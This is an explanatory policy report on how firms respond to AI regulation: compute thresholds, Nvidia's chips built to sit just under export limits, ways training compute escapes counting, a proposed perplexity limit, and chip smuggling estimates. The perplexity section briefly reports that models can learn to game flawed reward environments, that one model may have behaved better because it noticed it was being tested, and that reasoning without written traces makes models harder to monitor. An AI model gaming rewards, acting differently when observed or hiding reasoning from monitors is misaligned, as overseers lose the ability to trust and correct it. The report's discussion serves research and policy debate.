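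Their simplest example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose heads has a 70% chance when the forecast is 50%, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises that chance by two points. A forecaster who starts at 70% sees heads 74% of the time, raises the forecast to 74%, sees 74.8%, and eventually settles at 75%, where the forecast exactly matches the chance of heads. But a forecast of 83% has a smaller average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), although heads then comes up only 77% of the time. The higher forecast moves the chance of heads closer to 100%, which makes each toss easier to predict.

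Repeated updates to a rule settle when behaviour responds weakly enough to it, and the stable rule is then close to the optimal one. If behaviour responds more strongly, the updates may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one-half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the forecaster alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. An agency could fall into the same cycle if it inspected an industry only after a year with many violations, and its inspections stopped the violations. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that even a stable rule can be far from the optimal one.

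This difference matters for the compute threshold. A regulator that lowers the limit whenever it finds models clustered just below it will keep lowering it past 7.7 × 10^25, because a new group of smaller developers gathers below each new limit. If the regulator had worked out developers' best replies in advance, it would stop at 7.7 × 10^25 and tolerate the cluster.

### Game-theoretic models of AI regulation

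Often one company, the creator, trains a general-purpose AI model and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, asked what happens when a law sets a minimum level of safety. In their simplest example, the creator raises safety from zero to x at a cost of x², and the specialist raises it from x to y at a cost of (y − x)². The product brings in revenue of y. If the two companies split this equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25 to safety and makes a profit of 0.1875.

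A minimum of 0.49 for the specialist lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49, because the specialist must now reach the minimum however little the creator has done. With equal shares, the creator therefore invests nothing and earns 0.245, while the specialist makes the whole investment and earns about 0.005. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in games of this form, some minimum below the unregulated level lowers safety unless one company takes all the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't lower safety. With minimums of 0.5 for the creator and 1 for the specialist, safety rises to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than with no rule, because each can rely on the other to invest.

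Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a similar supply chain and found no backfiring. One provider serves several competing firms, accidents cost those firms money, and extra safety data reduces accidents with diminishing returns. In this model, a minimum standard for either side never lowers total investment in safety, though a strict one reduces profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' model having a simpler cost formula and omitting competition among the specialists and the details of bargaining. The order of moves also differs, as Laufer's companies agree on shares before they invest, while Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates fees.

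Neither paper fits its model to data from real companies, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, similar firms and no catastrophic risks, so the papers can't show whether a weak standard for specialists would reduce safety in practice. In both models, a standard just below current practice gains nothing, so a legislature has reason to find out what companies already do before it sets one.

Evolutionary models drop the assumption that the regulator moves first. Groups of users, developers and regulators each try different strategies, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which regulators earn 4 when users adopt AI and pay 0.5 to be strict. If users adopt AI regardless, a lenient regulator saves the 0.5 when developers comply, and developers facing lenient regulators save money by neglecting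 safety. In earlier mathematical work on the game, the usual result was that users trusted AI, developers made unsafe products and regulators were lenient. If users adopt AI only under strict regulators, a strict regulator earns 3.5 when developers comply and a lenient one earns nothing. If strictness costs 5 instead, the strict regulator loses 1 and does worse than the lenient one.

*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) simulated 64 different starting mixes of behaviour among AI companies, users and government. When rewards and fines were weak, all 64 ended in non-cooperation. These results depend on payoffs the researchers chose, so they are more useful for showing that a regulator's own incentives matter than for setting the size of a fine.

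### Where the models break

The regulator rarely knows a firm's costs. If it knows only that complying costs between $1 million and $20 million, the band in the threshold example could be anywhere from 11% to 54%. Firms know more about their own costs but have a reason to exaggerate them while a legislature is still deciding on a rule.

If everyone responded optimally to a threshold, the data would also show a sharp jump at the threshold and an empty gap beside it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that real data often lack this pattern. American credit scores from 2003 showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for loans at the best rates. Restaurant ratings on Yelp showed none at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. New York's school exit exams did show jumps, because teachers grading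 them moved pupils just over the pass mark, but the jumps vanished after a 2012 grading reform. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which people slightly misjudge the threshold they are aiming for, which smooths out the jump. AI developers are probably closer to the teachers, since they know the limit and control their compute closely. They may still leave a margin below the limit if they are unsure how the regulator will count operations.

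A best reply is only the best of the responses that the analyst listed, so omitting one option can matter more than a large error in the estimated cost of compliance. In the threshold example, a developer can avoid the rule only by training a smaller model, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer that trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and sells a smaller model distilled from it. Suppose that a developer can buy the missing capability through a method that doesn't count toward the threshold, at a premium h over the price of ordinary compute. For a developer that planned more than (1 + h) times the threshold, dropping below the limit then costs pT·(r·ln(1 + h) − h). With a premium of 5%, a $5 million compliance cost leads developers that planned up to 67% above the threshold to drop below it, instead of up to 26%. With a premium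 of 2%, it does so for developers that planned up to about 2.6 times the threshold.

A provider can also pass a test by combining two models that would each fail it. For example, a rule might limit a model's error rate to 10% for each of two groups of users. One model errs 4% of the time for the first group and 14% for the second, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each query to one of them at random has an error rate of 9% for both groups and passes. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study regulators who can see only a model's outputs. They prove that such a regulator can't exclude every failing provider and keep every compliant one unless any random mixture of failing models also fails. A limit on the average error across both groups would meet that condition, but it would permit a model that served one group badly.

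Firms also react to each other. A developer that planned 35% above the threshold would lose $8.8 million by dropping below it, so on its own it would pay the $5 million to comply. Suppose half of that loss comes from customers who would move to a rival's larger model. If the rival drops too, the loss is only $4.4 million, which is less than the cost of complying, so both developers drop. The same rule can therefore lead both to comply or both to drop, and the firms' costs don't determine which outcome occurs.

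When several decision-makers repeatedly adjust, their behaviour may not settle. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) proved that competing forecasters can move from stability to mathematical chaos if they make updates that are too large. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) gives a condition for stability based on how strongly each learner's change moves the others. For two learners that affect only each other, the product of the two effects must be less than one, so that a change shrinks as it passes back and forth. Both results concern learning algorithms, so applying them to companies' plans is an analogy.

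Finally, a Stackelberg game assumes that the first mover is committed to its move, but firms may doubt that a rule will last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a defence of one reversal, President Trump's decision to rescind Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Suppose that a developer can set up a compliance programme once for $20 million and use it for four models. If it expects the rule to last, the cost is $5 million per model and the band is 26%. If it expects repeal after the first model, that model bears the whole $20 million and the band widens to 54%. Doubt discourages responses that take years to pay off, however, such as moving a data centre abroad, because a firm has little reason to move to avoid a rule it doesn't expect to last.

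## Chips and models designed to stay under regulatory thresholds

Economists have measured bunching, the pile-up of cases just below a threshold, around tax brackets and labour laws. Their method is also useful for studying AI thresholds, though its results so far are much clearer for chips than for models.

### How economists measure bunching

Economists first count cases in narrow bins, such as firms with 45 employees, firms with 46 and so on. They then estimate how many cases each bin would hold without the threshold, which is harder. They usually fit a smooth curve to the bins well away from the threshold, where the rule shouldn't affect anyone's choice, and extend it through the bins near the threshold.

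The bunching is the sum of c − ĉ over the bins just below the threshold, where c is the actual number of cases in a bin and ĉ is the number on the curve. The number of missing cases is the sum of ĉ − c over the bins just above the threshold. If firms responded by shrinking, the two sums should roughly match. If cases are missing above the threshold with no excess below it, firms may have closed, moved abroad or dropped out of the data.

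A well-known example comes from France, where many labour laws, including a requirement to fund a works council, begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. In 2000, about 400 French manufacturers had 49 employees and only about 160 had 50. Firm sizes normally follow a power law, a smooth curve that would put only a few per cent fewer firms at 50 than at 49.

In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of the duties from the size of the spike and the gap. They could do this because more firms stay small when the duties cost more. They put the cost at the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The threshold calculation for an AI developer works in the opposite direction, predicting the response from a known compliance cost.

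Bunching just below 50 employees in tax filings shows that firms responded to the threshold, but not whether they avoided it by hiring fewer people or evaded it by misreporting their headcount. The French economist Philippe Askenazy and colleagues later compared firms' tax filings with their payroll records and found much less bunching in the payroll records, which suggests that some firms had 50 or more employees and reported 49.

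### Nvidia's chips for China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips for Chinese customers that fall just below the limits. Most of these chips have a counterpart that Nvidia sells elsewhere and did not design to meet the limits. The counterpart is a good guide to what Nvidia would have sold in China without the rule, so comparing the two chips shows Nvidia's response without the need for a statistical curve.

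The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic performance. That score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, and its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second. It met both thresholds and therefore needed a licence.

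The rule covered only chips that met both the arithmetic and the link-speed thresholds, so Nvidia could escape it by lowering either. It kept the arithmetic performance and slowed the links. The A800, which Nvidia confirmed was in production a month after the rule appeared, is an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023 as a version of the newer H100, with the links cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. It scored about 15,800 on arithmetic, more than three times the limit. The rule counted all of a chip's connections except those to its memory, but even with its ordinary server connection of 128 gigabytes per second, the H800 totaled 528, below the limit of 600.

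The H800's slower links between chips mattered less than its computing speed, which Nvidia had not reduced. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on links and made arithmetic performance enough by itself to trigger the licence requirement. It now called the measure *total processing performance*, and any chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence, including the A800 and H800. Data-centre chips also faced lower limits that depended on *performance density*, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. In practice, a chip with a density of at least 1.6 came under the rule at a total processing performance of 2,400, and one with a density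 of at least 3.2 came under it at 1,600.

The H20's figures fit the 2,400 limit much better than the 4,800 limit, which is often given as the reason for its design. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 2,368, which is 1.3% below 2,400. Its density of 2.9 is low enough that the 1,600 limit does not apply. Two smaller data-centre chips from the same period, the L20 and L2, each fall just below a different limit. The 4,800 limit did affect the design of the RTX 4090D, a gaming card. Gaming cards were exempt below 4,800, and the ordinary RTX 4090 scores about 5,285, so Nvidia switched off about a ninth of that card's processing cores to make the 4090D.

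| Chip for China | Quantity the rule limited | Limit | Chip's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Speed of links (GB/s) | 600 | 400 |
| H800 | Speed of links (GB/s) | 600 | 400 |
| H20 | Total processing performance | 2,400 | 2,368 |
| L20 | Performance density | 3.2 | 3.14 |
| L2 | Total processing performance | 1,600 | 1,544 |
| RTX 4090D | Total processing performance | 4,800 | 4,708 |

The values for the last four chips follow from Nvidia's published specifications and are all within 4% of a limit. Nvidia is very unlikely to have come this close to four different limits without aiming for them.

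The 2023 rule did reduce computing power, as the H20 can do only about 15% as much arithmetic per second as the H100. But Nvidia restored the fast links between chips, at 900 gigabytes per second, and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35). The speed at which a trained model generates text depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory, so the H20 was much better at running models than its arithmetic speed suggests. The rule had limited arithmetic speed, which matters most for training, just as developers were beginning to use more computing power for reasoning when models answer questions.

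In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, as did any chip matching its memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia expected this to cost up to $5.5 billion, mostly in inventory and purchase commitments. The Financial Times reported that the new limit on memory speed was 1,400 gigabytes per second. Within months Reuters described another chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with a memory speed of 1,398 gigabytes per second.

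The government changed the measured quantity twice, and each time Nvidia designed a chip that stayed under the new threshold. Nvidia had the A800 ready within weeks, while the government took a year to restrict it and about a year and a half to restrict the H20. Nvidia sold all of these chips lawfully and openly. Smuggling full-performance chips is a separate response.

### What the compute thresholds count

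For AI models, the equivalent number is training compute, and the laws disagree about both the limit and what to include.

| Law | Threshold | What counts as training compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | All computation meant to improve the model before release, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
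| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Largely the same as California, after amendments agreed in December 2025 |

*Pre-training* is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Reinforcement learning* comes later and rewards the model for good answers. *Synthetic data* is training text written by another model. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on training and another 2 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data. The European method counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its total is 9 × 10^25 and that the model falls outside SB 53.

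Falling below the compute threshold also has different consequences in the EU and California. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it used less than 10^25 operations, so a European developer gains less certainty by reducing training compute. In California, a model below 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model, but SB 53's main duties apply to the company. A large developer that has trained one model above the threshold must publish a safety framework whatever the size of its other models, and the framework must cover risks from using frontier models internally. Distilling a small model from a large unreleased one would spare the developer some paperwork for the small model, but SB 53 would still apply to the company.

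### How capability escapes the count

In a 2025 essay with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argued that training compute was becoming a worse measure of what a model can do. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now gain a good deal of capability from other methods.

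Training a model to reason can improve its performance with little extra compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 48% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while its reasoning model o1 answered 77% correctly. On a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI's best guess was that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, but it counts every operation equally. A developer near the limit can therefore improve its model by moving operations from pre-training to reasoning training, without changing the total.

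Part of o1's improvement came from letting the model work for longer on each answer. No law in the table counts this computation. The laws also don't count tools added to a finished model, such as web search or code execution, although OpenAI's o3 did much better with them. The developer pays for the extra computation every time someone uses the model, so substituting it for more training is best suited to a small number of valuable tasks.

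Distillation moves computation outside the count in another way. Three separate jobs use compute: training the large teacher model, running it to produce outputs, and training the smaller student on them. According to Epoch AI, policies typically count only the third. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and used only 3% of the compute that had gone into training the teacher. (An earlier version of the RAISE Act tried to close this gap. It would have covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million.)

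Some stages of model development are easy to overlook when counting training compute. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained on a large amount of synthetic data, and generating it took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. Reinforcement learning often relies on a *reward model*, a second model that scores the answers of the model being trained. Developers may generate millions of answers to build a reward model, and Epoch AI found that existing rules omit this computation.

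Developers have commercial reasons to use these methods with or without a law, but the methods also make it easier to avoid a threshold. Epoch AI doubts that regularly updating the threshold would be enough. Updates would work if developers were only getting better at pre-training, but the whole development process is changing, and nobody has a reliable way to convert between its parts.

Epoch AI still sees a use for compute thresholds. Developers largely decide on training compute before a run begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figure is comparable across companies. Regulators can use a threshold to identify models that deserve a closer look, even if it can't rank them. This works only if the most capable models remain above the threshold, and evidence from late 2026 casts doubt on that.

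### Whether developers train just under 10^26

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan attributed recent growth in capability mainly to better algorithms. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported a similar statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who added that many of the models had used far less than 10^26 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

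Training with far less compute than the SB 53 threshold suggests a motive other than avoiding the law, such as cost. A developer that wanted only to avoid SB 53 would stop just below the threshold, at perhaps 9 × 10^25 operations, to keep as much capability as the law allowed. So although these models are below the threshold and the law came into force in January 2026, they don't prove that developers are bunching, which would mean an excess of models near the threshold.

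Anthropic may also have exceeded the threshold when it wanted to. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commentator Vladimir Nesov noted that the disclosure does not rule out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that one of them used 3 × 10^26. If that is roughly right, Anthropic had to publish a safety framework anyway and would have gained very little by keeping its other models below the threshold.

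Anthropic's lobbying also suggests that it isn't trying to avoid regulation. 机器之心 reports that since June 2026 the company has called for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25. A company trying to stay below 10^26 to escape the rules would be unlikely to ask for this, or to announce where its models stood. The lobbying may be self-interested, since companies sometimes support rules that weigh more heavily on smaller rivals. In October 2026 the venture capitalist David Sacks objected to a federal bill drafted by Anthropic with a 10^25 threshold. He thought the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Even if Anthropic does want to burden smaller rivals, its models aren't under 10^26 in order to avoid regulation.

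On the available evidence, greater efficiency is the better explanation for Anthropic. The disclosure covers one company and gives no figures for individual models, so it can't rule out a response to regulatory thresholds by other developers or in a few borderline cases.

Kaplan expects that a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations, even without limiting its pace of research. Such a company would fall outside SB 53 without trying to. backslashN draws a similar conclusion about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers assumed.

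### Separating a response to the rule from greater efficiency

The most direct evidence would be exact compute totals for many models above and below the 10^26 threshold. If developers were responding to the rule, the totals would bunch just below the threshold, whereas greater efficiency alone would leave the distribution smooth there.

A regulator would probably need two or three years of data to detect even a fairly strong shift to below the limit. On Kumar and Manning's medians, developers would release about 14 models between 2026 and 2028 that used between one and two times the limit, and about 14 that used between half the limit and the limit. If half of the first group dropped below the limit, 7 models would be above it and 21 below. A split at least that lopsided would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In 2026 alone, however, the two groups would contain only about 9 models,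 and a split of 2 above and 7 below would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

A test for bunching would also need better data than outsiders have. Nesov had estimated that the models in one recent Claude line used 3 × 10^26 operations each, but now thinks some used less than 10^26. An error that large moves a model across the whole region where bunching would appear. Developers could resolve the uncertainty by giving a regulator the operation counts from their training logs, including the computation for synthetic data and reward models.

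Other comparisons would help while the numbers are small:

- **Lines with no legal meaning.** A pile-up at 10^26 but not at 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 would point to the law. Round numbers can attract engineers too, so 10^26 should be compared with other round numbers as well.
- **Developers with less at stake.** SB 53's heaviest duties fall only on large developers. If the law is the cause, a gap should be clearest among them and weaker among smaller companies and those that sell nothing in California or New York.
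- **Dates.** Developers that had planned a run before California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 had less chance to design around it. An efficiency trend that began years earlier needs no legal explanation.
- **Uncounted computation.** Better algorithms reduce the need for computation of every kind. A developer that cuts its training run to just below the limit while spending much more on a teacher model or on longer answers looks more like one responding to the rule.

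Records of the decision would be even stronger evidence. An auditor could look for a training plan that was scaled back after the company's lawyers saw it, or a run that engineers ended at 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP while the model was still improving quickly. Anyone can get similar evidence for chips by comparing the specifications of the A800 and A100, but a developer that trims a model has no larger version on sale to compare it with.

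### Perplexity as an alternative limit

One way to deal with rising efficiency is to measure what training achieves instead of what goes into it. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed this on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Critics immediately began looking for ways around the proposal, before any developer had adopted it.

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The text is split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the *loss*. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.761. If this uses natural logarithms, as is customary, the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 47%. GPT-4o's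 figure of 0.904 corresponds to about 40%.

Pachocki argues that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so new capabilities tend to arrive when prediction improves. He expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a shared limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

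Such a limit would matter soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times faster than before. An unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732 in November. At that rate, the company would enter Pachocki's window in two and a half months and reach the bottom in four.

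Perplexity fixes one fault in compute thresholds. When a better algorithm produces a stronger pre-trained model from the same number of operations, the loss falls even though compute stays the same. But perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously.

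Kaplan made this the first of three objections. 机器之心 gives the figures, which compare loss with an index that Anthropic compiles from many capability tests:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

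The second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change how it winds down the end of pre-training, add a second training objective, or let the format of its training data drift away from that of the test. Each would make the reported loss worse without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. In the threshold calculation, by contrast, most large models stayed above the line because dropping below it would have lost their developers revenue. If avoiding regulation costs nothing, even developers far past the limit have a reason to do it. Kaplan prefers an index of finished models partly because a company can lower its score only by selling a worse product or by lying about it.

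Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) independently found similar weaknesses in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Their simplest example is a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. An auditor would catch that trick but might struggle with a developer that trains its model to predict several tokens at once or changes how it splits text into tokens. People might not agree on whether such a change was gaming or ordinary research.

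Even among honest developers, loss per token is hard to compare because their software splits text differently. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 100. If the developer's software splits the passage into 130 tokens, the reported loss is 0.77 per token, and if it splits the passage into 200, the reported loss is 0.50, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would get different scores for the same quality of prediction. A regulator could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and testing all models on the same text.

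Kaplan's third objection is that a limit that stopped developers from improving pre-training could push them toward reinforcement learning. They could take a smaller pre-trained model and apply far more reinforcement learning to it. They might even move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. Kaplan thinks this route is more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in how one of them awards points can teach a model to earn points in ways its developers never wanted.

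The evidence for this last step is thin. Anthropic put four models of increasing size through later training together, and the larger ones misbehaved less in an automated audit, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This supports the view that a stronger pre-trained model is easier to align, but the experiment didn't compare a small model that had heavy reinforcement learning with a large one that had little, which is the choice a limit would create. The largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, as Kaplan acknowledges, so it may have behaved better for the test. OpenAI has also found that models with a lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models would improve as well.

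Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticism but would still adopt the limit if a competent third party enforced it. They expect that auditors would notice the worst gaming and that developers could then amend the standard. They worry more that, under a limit on perplexity alone, companies would keep discovering better training methods and store them. A company that broke the agreement could then use them all at once. They would therefore also restrict research on pre-training algorithms.

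Whether a perplexity limit would do more good than harm depends largely on how far developers can get with reinforcement learning alone. Larsen and colleagues think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into AI researchers better than any human. If so, a perplexity limit would leave the most important training method unrestricted, and Kaplan's concern about pushing developers towards that method would matter more.

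Kaplan would combine several measures, including a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Such an index would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. But a developer can score a model on the index only after building it, so Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning.

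## Responses to chip export controls: smuggling, rented computing and domestic chips

When the United States restricted AI chip exports, Nvidia designed weaker chips for China. Chinese companies that wanted more computing power than those chips offered could buy smuggled chips, rent chips in foreign data centres or buy Chinese ones. They could also train on the outputs of American models, which reduced the computing power they needed. A company that loses one of these options can turn to another, so a rule aimed at one affects the rest.

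### What the controls forbid in December 2026

Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, normally refuses to grant one. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made an exception for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. It allows case-by-case decisions on chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. China may receive at most half as many units of a chip as American customers do, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The exception covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit just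 under the limits.

Few H200s have reached China. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that "very few" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October and had since stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). She gave no reason, but Beijing had restricted imports. AsiaOne also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips at $34,000 each, roughly what one large Asian customer paid on average for Nvidia hardware.

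Since 19 November a BIS rule has also restricted the use of foreign data centres to serve Chinese companies. Congress has not yet enacted a law on remote access or chip tracking. In early December, three bills were close to being added to the annual defence bill after the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed them (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), one would ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months and restrict remote access; another would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips; and the third would tighten limits on chip-making equipment.

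### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An *H100-equivalent* is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a single newer chip can count as two or more. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

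Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling into China, one from evidence of chips leaving lawful trade and the other from chips on sale in China. A smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

The first method, based on diversion, starts from a list of twelve alleged cases involving a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scales the result up to account for undiscovered cases. Its median assumption is that reporters and investigators have found 25% of the trade, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (one of its notes gives 10% to 60%).

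A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed detection rate. If three-quarters of the chips in the largest case, half of those in the second largest and all of the rest reached China, the total is about 191,000 H100-equivalents, or 153,000 after Epoch AI's typical 20% reduction for inaccurate reporting. If investigators found a quarter of the trade, the full amount is about 610,000, not far from the median of 530,000 in Epoch AI's simulations. It would be 1.5 million with a detection rate of 10%, and 190,000 with a rate of 80%.

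No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI based its estimate partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that investigators detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That is plausible for large suppliers with years of records, but less so for small dealers.

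The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers, so it increases the total to include buyers who arrange their own imports. Over 2024 and 2025, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

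The final estimate is the average of the two sets of simulations. Averaging also narrowed the uncertainty interval, which is justified only if the two methods make different mistakes. They may make some of the same ones, because they rely on some of the same cases and press reports.

An earlier estimate came from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It estimated that these chips supplied 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, though the figure could be anywhere from 1% to 40%. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians:

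| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |

The three estimates agree fairly well on the number of chips but less well on their computing power, because Epoch AI thinks a larger share were newer models. Their agreement is weak confirmation, since ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's method of counting sellers also follows CNAS.

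### What has been alleged and what has been proved

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, and no court has convicted anyone in either. In the larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, with routing $2.5 billion of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself. Epoch AI counts about 141,000 H100-equivalents from this case. The indictment explicitly says that only $510 million worth of servers reached China, but other passages suggest prosecutors believe more than half did. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China.

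Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, gives another reason to suspect that the servers didn't stay with the Bangkok company that reportedly received them. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. This evidence is circumstantial, but it doesn't depend on any participant's account.

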